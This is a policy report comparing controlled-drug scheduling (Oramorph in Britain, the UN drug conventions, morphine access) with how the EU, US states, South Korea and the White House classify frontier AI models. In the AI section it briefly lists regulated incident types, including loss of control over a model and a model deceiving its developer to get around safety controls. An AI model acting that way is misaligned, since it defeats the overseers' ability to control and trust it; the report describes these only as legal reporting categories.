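Hospitals like the liquid because it involves less paperwork and lets them treat patients and send them home faster. Sherwood worries that a patient who goes home with a bottle may ask a family doctor for more, and that the doctor may continue a drug the hospital meant only for a few days. The sugar and alcohol in the liquid may also make it more addictive for some people.

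### Coroners' warnings about Oramorph

When coroners in England and Wales investigate an unexpected death and believe that action would prevent more deaths, they must send a report to an organisation that could take that action. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Investigation*, from September 2021, searched the reports that the judiciary had published since 2013 and found 13 in which Oramorph or another morphine sulfate solution was directly linked to the cause of death.

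In three reports, the coroners asked for tighter restrictions. One concerned a woman in south Manchester who died in 2015 or early 2016 after taking a mixture of prescribed and illicit drugs. The coroner could not find out who had collected her last Oramorph prescription. She accepted that the strength of the liquid might not need control but questioned "the issuing of 500mls without control". In April 2021, after a woman died of an accidental overdose, a coroner in Cornwall also could not find out who had collected the bottle, because nobody had to sign for it. A third coroner, who found that a patient had died of natural causes but had received Oramorph incorrectly, objected that the drug's classification depended on its strength.

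Other deaths had more to do with how people took the medicine. A man in West Sussex who had been prescribed Oramorph after back surgery died of an accidental overdose. He was known to "swig out of the bottle" instead of measuring his dose.

The National Health Service had received similar warnings from its own staff. In 2016 its South West region told prescribers about a woman who was taking six litres of the solution every two weeks, or about 860 milligrams of morphine sulfate a day. That is more than eight times the daily dose above which doctors in New South Wales now generally need official approval. The region also noted that a 300-millilitre bottle contains as much morphine as sixty 10-milligram capsules, and worried that Schedule 5 might lead doctors to think the liquid was safer than the capsules.

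The 13 reports show that the risk is real but give little indication of its size. Coroners write them only when they think someone should act, so they don't cover every death from the liquid. The investigation also did not compare deaths from the liquid with deaths from tablets, per patient or per dose. That comparison would be the best evidence on whether the lighter tier causes more deaths.

### Whether to move it to Schedule 2

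Most of the pain specialists The Pharmaceutical Journal interviewed favoured tighter control. They mainly argued that a limit on concentration doesn't account for the size of the bottle. John Hughes, then dean of the Faculty of Pain Medicine, noted that the three bottle sizes contain 200, 600 and 1,000 milligrams of morphine. Cathy Price and Michael Serpell, trustees of the charity Pain Concern, said that putting the liquid in Schedule 5 without a limit on volume "doesn't make pharmacological sense".

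The British rule uses concentration, which is easy to check and somewhat related to danger, since a spoonful of weak solution is less harmful than a spoonful of strong solution. But a patient who drinks from the bottle is at risk from the total amount of morphine, which the rule does not measure. Training compute has a similar weakness as a measure for AI models.

Cathy Stannard, a consultant in pain medicine, argued that patients would lose little if doctors prescribed fast-acting tablets instead of the liquid. She said the tablets cost the same for an equal dose and that the liquid does not reach its peak level in the blood any sooner. Her argument is weaker for people who cannot swallow tablets, who are among those who most need a liquid.

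The case against rescheduling is mostly about delay. Emma Davies, a specialist pain pharmacist, did not expect "huge objections" to rescheduling but thought that getting doses to palliative patients in hospital on time would be a significant concern. Some hospitals already treat Oramorph as a Schedule 2 drug and require two nurses to check each dose, so the change is workable in at least some places. The Home Office made a broader version of the same argument in its 2016 reply to the Manchester coroner, saying that limiting how much Oramorph doctors could prescribe might have unintended consequences and harm some patients' care.

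Under Schedule 2, the pharmacist would have to find out who was collecting the bottle and record the supply, which would have helped the coroners in Manchester and Cornwall establish what had happened. Doctors would have to write out the total quantity, and some might notice that they were prescribing too much. But registers and locked cupboards would not stop a patient from drinking out of the bottle at home. A limit on volume, which the Manchester coroner suggested, would address that danger more directly and leave small bottles easy for hospitals to use.

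The government has adopted neither change. In 2021 the Home Office told The Pharmaceutical Journal that it had no plans to consider rescheduling oral morphine. The liquid was still in Schedule 5 in February 2026, when Sherwood noted that coroners were continuing to identify it in their reports. The following month Wood (2026), the chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, sent ministers *ACMD plans for the delivery of advice*, which lists the Council's current and planned reviews. The list includes a study of whether controls on two other prescription drugs, pregabalin and gabapentin, are sufficient, but nothing on oral morphine.

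For now, people who want less of the liquid in circulation are trying to change how doctors prescribe it. Sherwood spent three and a half years tracking prescriptions in Weymouth and Portland, on the south coast of England, and showing colleagues a photograph of the morphine, sugar and alcohol in a 300-millilitre bottle. Prescriptions fell significantly, although without a comparison area it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to her campaign. OpenPrescribing has since added two national measures based on her work. One tracks the total volume that doctors prescribe per registered patient, and the other prescriptions for more than 300 millilitres.

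## What the drug treaties have and have not made uniform

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), amended in 1972, has its own lists of drugs and sets minimum duties for each. Nearly every country has joined the Convention, so it is the obvious explanation for why the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia control ordinary morphine in much the same way. It does not prescribe how countries number or arrange their national schedules. The British rule on weak morphine solution matches the most lenient treatment the Convention allows, and the stricter American and Australian rules also comply with it.

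The Convention covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis. A related treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, covers most other controlled drugs, including diazepam, LSD and MDMA. According to a guide by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the treaties aim to prevent abuse and to keep the drugs available for medicine and science.

The treaty lists are also numbered confusingly. Morphine is in Schedule I of the 1961 Convention. Schedule II contains weaker opioids such as codeine, and Schedule III contains preparations that governments may control more lightly. Schedule IV is the strictest, despite its number. It repeats some Schedule I drugs, including heroin, which governments may ban outside research.

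### How a drug gets onto a treaty list

Any government that has joined the Convention, or the World Health Organization (WHO), can propose a change to the lists. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent scientists, then reviews the evidence. WHO recommends control of a new drug if its potential for abuse and its ill effects are similar to those of drugs already in Schedule I or II, or if it can be converted into one of them. WHO doesn't need an absolute scale of danger because it compares each new drug with those already listed.

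In October 2025 the committee reviewed two nitazenes, which are very strong synthetic opioids. In the later debate, WHO's representative described both as more potent than morphine and fentanyl (United Nations, 2026). Nobody knew how many people were using them. For one, N-desethyl etonitazene, WHO had laboratory confirmation of at least three deaths. That was enough evidence for listing, because the drug acted like others on the list and had no known medical use.

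The convertibility test can keep a fairly harmless substance under strict control. According to WHO (2026), the committee found that chewing coca leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose significant risks to public health. It still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because traffickers can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine.

WHO only advises, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments that meets in Vienna, decides. Under the 1961 Convention, the Commission can accept a recommendation by a simple majority of the members present and voting. The 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of all members, or 36 votes. In March 2026 the Commission listed two nitazenes, one by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining, and the other by 49 to none. It also voted 49 to none to put MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic drug that imitates cannabis, under the 1971 treaty.

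These votes were nearly unanimous, though the Commission was otherwise divided. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by a network of organisations that campaign for drug policy reform, reports that every resolution at the same session went to a vote, for the second year in a row. Members had previously negotiated until nobody objected. Governments that disagree about drug policy in general can apparently still agree that a particular new opioid is dangerous. Agreement is harder to reach on older and more widely used drugs. In 2020 the Commission voted by only 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, leaving it in Schedule I.

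A decision under the 1961 Convention binds every party, including governments that voted against it and those without a seat on the Commission. A government can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision within 90 days, but the controls stay in force during the review.

### How long a decision takes

The nitazene decisions of 2026 took about seven months from expert review to legal effect. The expert committee met from 20 to 22 October 2025, the Commission voted in March, and the UN Secretary-General notified governments on 29 May 2026. The controls applied from that day, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). Controls on MDMB-FUBINACA began on 25 November, about 13 months after the review, because the 1971 treaty gives governments 180 days after the notification to prepare.

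The wait is longer when counted from the first laboratory reports. Laboratories first reported one of the nitazenes to UNODC in 2021 and the other in 2023. They first reported MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015, eleven years before the treaty controls began, and 26 countries had found it by the time governments acted.

National law can add more months. Four other nitazenes that the Commission had listed in March 2025 came under the treaty that June, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025). The United States put two of the four permanently in its own Schedule I from 22 January 2026, more than seven months after the treaty controls began. It did so to meet its treaty obligations, according to the order in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. American officials can, however, control a new drug temporarily while they prepare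 a permanent rule.

Some countries control drugs before the treaty requires it. China's delegate told the Commission in March 2026 that his country had already banned nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole families, so it does not need to add each new variant separately. Ghana, by contrast, had to control the three new drugs even though its monitoring had not found any of them in the country.

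This speed depends on new opioids being easy to compare with morphine. A chemist can identify a new opioid by its structure, and a laboratory can compare its action with morphine's at the same receptor.

### The minimum duties, and the freedom to exceed them

Once a drug is in Schedule I of the Convention, each government has to:

- limit its manufacture, trade, possession and use to medical and scientific purposes;
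- license the companies that make and sell it;
- require a prescription before a patient can have it;
- make manufacturers, traders and hospitals record what they receive and supply, and keep the records for at least two years;
- authorise each import and export separately;
- treat deliberate breaches as crimes, and make serious ones punishable by prison or another loss of liberty.

This list matches what the rules for ordinary morphine in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have in common. The Convention has no rule on the duties where the three countries differ, which are refills, the type of cupboard a pharmacy must use, how often a doctor must count the stock and who must watch its destruction.

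The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the treaty is responsible for much of the similarity. The Convention replaced several older treaties, and both the United States and Britain had national laws restricting morphine by 1920. Officials in all three countries also had the same medical evidence about a drug that doctors had used for more than a century. They might have written similar rules without the Convention.

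The Convention sets a minimum level of control. Article 39 lets any government be stricter, but governments have no matching right to be more lenient. One of the article's examples is applying the full Schedule I controls to mild preparations in Schedule III, as Australia does with weak morphine solution.

The Convention requires less control over codeine than over morphine. Codeine is in its Schedule II, and governments may let pharmacies sell Schedule II drugs without a prescription. Australia has required a prescription for all codeine since 2018, while British pharmacies still sell some low-dose codeine tablets over the counter, and both countries comply with the treaty.

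### Estimates and certificates

The Convention also controls quantities. Every year, each government sends an estimate of its needs to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). The Economic and Social Council elects the Board's 13 experts, three from WHO's list and ten from a list of governments' nominees, but all are supposed to act independently.

For a drug such as morphine, the estimate is the amount that patients and researchers will use, plus the amount that factories will turn into other products, plus whatever the country needs to bring its stocks up to the planned level. (Governments add any special stocks, such as those for the armed forces.) Suppose a country expects patients to use 100 kilograms of morphine and factories to convert another 20. It has 25 kilograms in stock and wants 30 at the end of the year. Its estimate is

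100 + 20 + (30 − 25) = 125 kilograms.

The country must then keep its manufacturing and imports within limits based on the estimate. If it ends the year with 10 kilograms more than the rules allow, the INCB subtracts those 10 from the next year's total. A government that runs short can submit a higher estimate at any time, with an explanation.

The INCB can change a government's estimate only with that government's agreement, but it can publish its own figure if they disagree. If a government sends no estimate, the INCB makes one for it. The estimates also limit other countries, which must not allow exports that would take the buyer over its total.

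Governments enforce the limits at the border with certificates. An importer of morphine tablets first gets a certificate from its own government approving the shipment. The exporter must show this certificate to the exporting government to get an export authorisation. One copy of the authorisation travels with the drugs, and another goes to the importing government, which sends it back with a note of how much arrived. If some of the morphine disappears on the way, the two governments' figures won't match. Customs officers must detain a shipment that lacks the paperwork.

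Each shipment needs approval from two governments, but they do not have to schedule the drug the same way. Article 31 of the United Nations treaty also forbids a government from knowingly allowing exports that break the importing country's law. This applies even to the mild preparations in Schedule III, for which the treaty does not require certificates. When Australia imported British morphine solution in 2023, it could insist on its own stricter rules, and Britain had a treaty duty to respect them.

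### What the INCB can do about a government that breaks the rules

The INCB's powers escalate slowly. If it has good reason to think that a country is seriously endangering the Convention's aims, it can confidentially ask the government for an explanation or propose talks. It can then call on the government to fix the problem and suggest a study inside the country, which requires the government's consent. If that fails, it can report the matter to the other parties and to the UN. Its strongest measure is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with that country, which requires the votes of nine of the INCB's 13 members.

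Even then, the INCB can only make recommendations. It cannot fine a government, strike down a national law or move a drug to another national schedule. Countries could also opt out of some of these provisions when they joined.

Some governments have departed from the Convention's limits. Canada legalised the sale of recreational cannabis in 2018, although the Convention limits the drug to medical and scientific use, and has kept its law despite repeated objections from the INCB. Bolivia left the Convention to protect coca chewing and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation, which the treaty allows unless a third of the parties object.

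The controls on trade in medical morphine work better, probably because governments have their own reasons to follow them. An exporting country that ignores the certificates risks supplying traffickers, and an importing country may be unable to buy morphine without them.

### Seven drugs in three countries

If the treaties make classification more uniform, countries should agree more about the drugs on the treaty lists than about other drugs. The table compares six drugs on the lists with ketamine, an anaesthetic that is not on them. The British column gives each drug's schedule, which governs lawful handling, and then its class, which sets criminal penalties.

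| Drug | Treaty list | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | 1961, Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedule 2, Class A | Schedule 8 |
| Diamorphine (heroin) | 1961, Schedules I and IV | Schedule I | Schedule 2, Class A | Schedule 9 |
| Cannabis | 1961, Schedule I | Schedule I in early 2026, with a move to Schedule III under way | Schedule 1, or Schedule 2 for most medicinal products; Class B | Schedule 9, or Schedule 8 for most medicinal products |
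| Codeine | 1961, Schedule II | Schedule II, or Schedules III and V for weaker mixtures | Schedule 2, or Schedule 5 for weaker preparations; Class B, but Class A for injections | Schedule 8, or Schedule 4 for weaker mixtures |
| Diazepam | 1971, Schedule IV | Schedule IV | Schedule 4, Class C | Schedule 4 |
| MDMA | 1971, Schedule I | Schedule I | Schedule 1, Class A | Schedule 9, or Schedule 8 for one psychiatric treatment |
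| Ketamine | None | Schedule III | Schedule 2, Class B | Schedule 8 |

The three countries broadly agree on morphine, codeine and diazepam. All three put morphine and pure codeine in their strictest tier for medicines, have a lighter tier for weaker codeine products, and treat diazepam more leniently than morphine. The diazepam row shows a four for each country only by coincidence, since Australia's Schedule 4 is for prescription medicines in general. But a codeine tablet in the lighter tier can contain up to 100 milligrams of codeine in Britain, 90 in the United States and 30 in Australia, and the American and Australian rules also require another active medicine in the tablet.

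The three countries disagree about the medical use of diamorphine, cannabis and MDMA. They differ most on diamorphine, even though it is on the strictest treaty list. Britain is the only one of the three that lets doctors prescribe it.

The gap for ketamine is smaller. All three countries let doctors use it but restrict it, though no treaty required them to, and they differ only in how tightly. The United States puts it one tier below morphine, while Britain and Australia put it in the same tier.

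On this evidence, a place on the treaty lists does not guarantee closer agreement. But one unlisted drug is too few for a fair test, so it helps to consider two more. Tramadol, an opioid painkiller outside the treaties, is a prescription medicine in all three countries. The United States and Britain add extra controls, which are lighter than those for morphine. The countries differ much more on kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects that is also outside the treaties. Cannabis Law Report gives it as an example of a drug that American federal law leaves unscheduled, while Australia puts it in Schedule 9 with heroin. Britain has no schedule for it but bans its sale under a general law on psychoactive substances.

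No drug on the treaty lists has as wide a gap between countries' controls as kratom. The United States leaves kratom unscheduled, but it would breach the Convention if it did the same with diamorphine. So the treaties seem to reduce disagreement mainly by ruling out the most lenient option. They do much less to settle which of the stricter tiers a drug belongs in.

Even this may exaggerate the treaties' effect. Governments usually put a drug on the lists because most of them already want to control it, as the votes on nitazenes suggest, so some of the agreement about listed drugs must predate their listing. A table of seven drugs can't separate that earlier agreement from the treaties' effect. That would require following many drugs over time to see whether national rules became more alike after each vote.

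### Why ketamine is still outside the treaties

Ketamine remains outside international control by choice. WHO has reviewed it several times and advised against control, mainly because surgeons in poor countries rely on it. It is cheap, and they can use it safely without the equipment that other anaesthetics need. Controls that work well in London might leave a rural hospital in a poor country without an anaesthetic.

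Pressure for a new review of ketamine is growing. In January 2026, ACMD's *Ketamine* (2026), a report by the British government's drug advisers, recommended that ministers consider supporting further work at WHO on international control. In March, Kenya made a similar request to WHO at the Commission, covering ketamine and tramadol. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) sets out the agenda for WHO's October 2026 review, which includes two other anaesthetics, etomidate and medetomidine, but not ketamine.

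2-Fluorodeschloroketamine, a close chemical relative of ketamine, has had a quicker path to international control. INCB's *Green List* (2024), which helps governments fill in their annual returns, records its addition to Schedule II of the 1971 treaty. The drug has no medical role, and governments have little to lose by controlling such drugs.

The British advisers also decided, though not unanimously, against recommending a stricter national class for ketamine. Illicit use had kept rising after Britain moved the drug from Class C to Class B in 2014, and nearly everyone the advisers consulted doubted that another change of class would have much effect on its own.

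### Why countries disagree about medical use

The Convention limits drugs to "medical and scientific purposes" but doesn't define a medical purpose. It requires a government to ban heroin and the other Schedule IV drugs, except for research, only if "in its opinion" conditions in its own country make a ban the best way to protect public health. Two governments can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same studies and both comply.

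That wording suited the countries that negotiated it. The United States had stopped the legal manufacture of heroin in 1924, and Australia banned imports in 1953. The British government planned its own ban in 1955 but dropped it after doctors protested. By 1961 Britain would have found it hard to accept a treaty that banned heroin outright, and the United States would have found it hard to accept one that required countries to allow it.

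In a more recent case, Australia began in 2023 to let specially authorised psychiatrists prescribe MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder, although its regulator had not approved any MDMA product. The following year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MDMA for the same condition and asked for another trial. The 1971 treaty allows "very limited medical purposes" for the drugs in its Schedule I, so both the Australian scheme and the American refusal are consistent with it.

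Even when two countries put a drug in the same schedule, patients may be able to get it in only one of them, because countries have different rules on prescribing unapproved products. Cannabis Law Report points out that moving marijuana to the American Schedule III would not by itself let doctors prescribe it, because the FDA would still have to approve a product. In Britain and Australia, doctors can already prescribe some unapproved cannabis products.

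Cannabis Law Report criticizes the treaties, like the American schedules, for having no list for drugs that adults could buy for pleasure under strict rules on marketing and strength. A government that wants to allow such sales has to break the Convention, argue that the Convention permits them, or withdraw from it.

### Countries that copy the treaty lists

Some countries' labels follow the treaties more closely than those of the United States, Britain and Australia. *Classifications of Controlled Substances* (Dragic, Lee and Wertheimer, 2015) compared 23 countries and reported that Spain had no separate national lists and that its courts referred directly to the UN schedules. In France, two national lists matched Schedules I and II of the 1961 Convention, a third covered drugs from the 1971 treaty, and a fourth covered drugs that France controlled on its own, including ketamine. The paper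 is a student project with some errors, such as an outdated class for cannabis in Britain, so it is more useful for examples than for current law.

France and Spain could both put morphine on their equivalent of the treaty's Schedule I and still set different limits on how long a prescription can last. France's fourth list also shows that even a country that follows the treaty closely may want to control drugs that other countries have not agreed to list.

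### Uniform lists inside the United States and Australia

Federations have the same problem on a smaller scale, because their states can write their own drug laws. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, produced a Uniform Controlled Substances Act in 1970 with the same five schedules as the federal law. Gallagher and colleagues count 44 states that have adopted it.

Under the model act, when federal officials add a drug to a schedule or move it to a different one, the state agency makes the same change after 30 days unless it objects. The state's schedules therefore follow the federal ones by default. This is much quicker than waiting for 50 legislatures to pass a law about each new opioid.

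Many US states allow the sale of cannabis for medical or recreational use, while federal law has continued to ban it. Cannabis Law Report notes that in some parts of the country a hospice patient who takes marijuana for cancer pain commits a federal crime each time. Justice Clarence Thomas of the Supreme Court has called the result a "contradictory and unstable state of affairs". States can add to federal controls, but they cannot override a federal ban. A state's more lenient cannabis schedule has therefore protected people only when federal officials chose not to prosecute.

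Australia, by contrast, started with a national list, the Poisons Standard, which the states then adopt. In Tasmania, the health minister does this by order. The Tasmanian Government's *Poisons (Application of Uniform Standard) Amendment Order 2026* (2026), which the minister signed on 3 February, amended the order that applies the national standard. It took effect eight days later, when the government published notice of it.

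Morphine is in Schedule 8 in both Hobart and Sydney because the states adopt a common list. The duties can still differ because each state writes its own rules for Schedule 8 medicines. The New South Wales dose limit, for example, is not in the Poisons Standard.

Australian states could refuse to adopt a change to the national list, and the American model act lets state agencies object to one. Both systems work because most states usually see no reason to disagree about a particular drug, and following the national list saves them from assessing the drug themselves.

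### Similar schedules, very different use

Nearly every country has accepted the same minimum duties for morphine, but a patient's chance of getting it varies widely. The best current figures cover all internationally controlled opioid medicines, including morphine. UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that in 2024 the amount available per person in low- and middle-income countries was less than 6% of the amount in high-income countries. About 87% of the world's people lived in countries where availability was below the global average.

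The gap is shrinking. Between 2015 and 2024, availability per person rose by 263% in the poorer countries and fell by 15% in the richer ones. But the poorer countries started from a very low level. Working backwards from these figures, they had less than about 1.5% of the richer countries' level in 2015.

Individual countries differ even more. According to IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), Americans used 27,709 standard daily doses of opioids per million people per day, about 300 times the 92 used in Namibia. Heavy prescribing contributed to an epidemic of addiction and overdose in the United States, so the American figure is not a target. But many Namibians with cancer or serious injuries must be going without opioids they need.

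According to a United Nations press release on the INCB's report for 2025, many countries still have difficulty obtaining medicines that contain morphine, even though global supplies are sufficient for the needs that governments report. A worldwide shortage is therefore not the cause, but a government that expects few patients to receive morphine will submit a low estimate, which makes the world's supply look sufficient on paper.

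Rich countries also differ in which opioids they use. UNODC's *Opioids for medical use* shows that oxycodone and hydrocodone are most common in North America, especially the United States, while fentanyl is most widely used in North America and in western and central Europe. All three drugs are in Schedule I of the Convention, along with morphine, so the treaty list does not explain which one a doctor chooses.

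The Convention sets a minimum for control but no maximum, which partly explains low use. Human Rights Watch's *Drug Control and Access to Controlled Medicines*, from about 2010, described national rules that went far beyond the treaty. In Ukraine, three doctors had to sign each morphine prescription. Outpatients in Georgia collected their morphine from special pharmacies in police stations, and those in Syria needed permission from the health ministry in Damascus. Hospitals in many Indian states needed up to five licences to stock morphine. All of these rules were compatible with the treaty's controls, though several of the countries may have changed them since.

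Even an optional measure in the Convention can have a large effect. The Convention lets governments require doctors to prescribe drugs such as morphine on official forms with counterfoils. Human Rights Watch quotes WHO's observation that special forms with several copies typically cut prescribing by half or more. Some of the lost prescriptions were presumably unnecessary, but the requirement applies equally to those that dying patients need.

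The treaty's detailed rules are also about preventing excess, although its preamble calls for "adequate provision" of pain relief and the INCB has a duty to try to ensure that drugs are available. A country that imports too much morphine has the surplus deducted from its next year's allowance, while one that imports far too little faces no comparable consequence.

Looser rules alone would not be enough, because poor countries also lack money, trained staff and reliable distribution. Human Rights Watch identifies the training of health workers as a particular problem. In Tanzania, a hospital that wanted oral morphine had to send a pharmacist to fetch it from the capital, a trip of up to three days. Access has since become a leading political issue at the Commission. IDPC reports that governments debated it at length in March 2026, and that China and India tried to align themselves with the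 African countries that had raised it for years.

Governments can often improve access to morphine without changing the treaty or the drug's place on their lists. In 2006 Colombia raised the limit on a single prescription for oral morphine from 10 days' supply to 30. Jordan has let all doctors prescribe morphine since 2004, when previously only cancer specialists could, and Uganda let specially trained nurses prescribe it too. The Convention had allowed all of these arrangements since the 1960s.

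## How governments decide which AI models face special rules

No treaty lists AI models the way the Single Convention lists morphine, so each government decides for itself which models need special rules. The European Union, South Korea and three American states start with the amount of computation used to train a model. The US federal government tests models one at a time for their ability to hack computers. China makes companies register chatbots and similar services before the public can use them. The United Kingdom and Australia have no special legal category for frontier models.

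Under the compute-based laws, a developer makes the first decision on whether its own model faces special rules, whereas a drug company does not choose the schedule for its own product. The developer decides first because only it knows exactly how much compute it used.

### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, developers of all general-purpose AI models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Developers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties. The Act defines a systemic-risk model as one with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

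That definition is hard to apply directly, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the cut-off or learning that it will. To avoid the stricter rules, it has to show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which it can argue when it notifies the Commission. If a model is below the cut-off, the Commission has to show that the stricter rules are needed.

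The Commission can designate a model below the cut-off on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Act gives the Commission seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Like the eight factors in American drug law, the seven criteria have no assigned weights or passing score. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

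The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, for example if better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. Its decision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. The Code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach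 within five and a death within ten. They should also bring in outside evaluators for most new models, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before its release.

Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a formal European standard would do so, and none exists yet for these models. The Act gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

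### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its cut-off at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes any later training the developer does to adapt or improve the model. The hypothetical model above, at 6 × 10^24 operations, is below both cut-offs. With ten times as many parameters, it would take 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the EU presumption would apply but the Californian law would not. If the developer also used ten times as much data, the total would be 6 × 10^26, which is above both cut-offs.

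A company that trains a model above 10^26, or starts to, becomes a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include a death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. (Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.)

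The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models. The company decides most of the content, but the framework becomes binding once it is published, and California can fine the company for breaking it. Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

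New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same two cut-offs, 10^26 operations and $500 million. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that New York's RAISE Act, as amended to match California more closely, does not count companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. American Legal Blogger gives the same figures for Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026.

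The three laws differ more in their duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits and transparency reports from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

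California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026).

Illinois's AI safety law differs most from California's and New York's in requiring an audit. The developer must pay an independent outsider to check each year whether it is complying with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that legislators in California and New York put mandatory outside checks into drafts of their bills and then removed them. In those two states, a company only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

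In all three states, each company works out for itself whether it is above the cut-offs, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks the law. Changing the cut-offs generally requires a new statute. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the RAISE Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can make rules. However, *Legal Considerations* explains that an American regulation can usually clarify a statute's definition but not override it, so the office probably can't move the cut-off from 10^26 to 10^25. American states will find it harder than the European Commission to react if developers learn to train dangerous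 models with less compute.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems were trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, and also meet criteria set by the Minister of Science and ICT for how advanced and risky they are. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents, and report the results to the ministry.

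The compute figure is in an enforcement decree, so the government can change it without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Act's second category, "high-impact AI", depends on what people use a system for, and covers uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. A small model that a bank uses to judge borrowers can therefore face duties that don't apply to a much larger model that people use to write stories, as long as the larger model is below the compute cut-off.

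Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean safety duties refer to risks in general and to harm to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not to any of the catastrophic dangers in the European Code, such as biological weapons or loss of control. A company could use the same compute records to check whether the rules in South Korea and California apply to it, but it would have to write different risk assessments.

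### The White House order of June 2026

The United States has no federal law that sorts AI models into tiers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) described agreement in Congress as elusive. After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026) said that members of the new Congress wanted to regulate AI but that any bill would need to survive a presidential veto.

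President Trump has instead created a category by executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, requires three agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials but does not need their agreement.

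A developer can ask the government whether a model still in training would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies such as power suppliers and banks can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers get the model.

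The tests cover only cyber capabilities. Under the text of the order, a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

Developers have no legal duty to take part. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-approval of AI models. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and the main legal worry about that draft was that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would give the government access.

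Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan leaves out cheaper open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The framework was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

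The government can therefore move the cut-off, widening or narrowing its reviews, without public notice or consultation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in June. Just Security objected that the NSA could designate a model through a secret procedure, and that the model might then stay with a small circle of partners indefinitely. American drug law is much more open even in an emergency, because the government names the drug in a notice 30 days before temporarily listing it.

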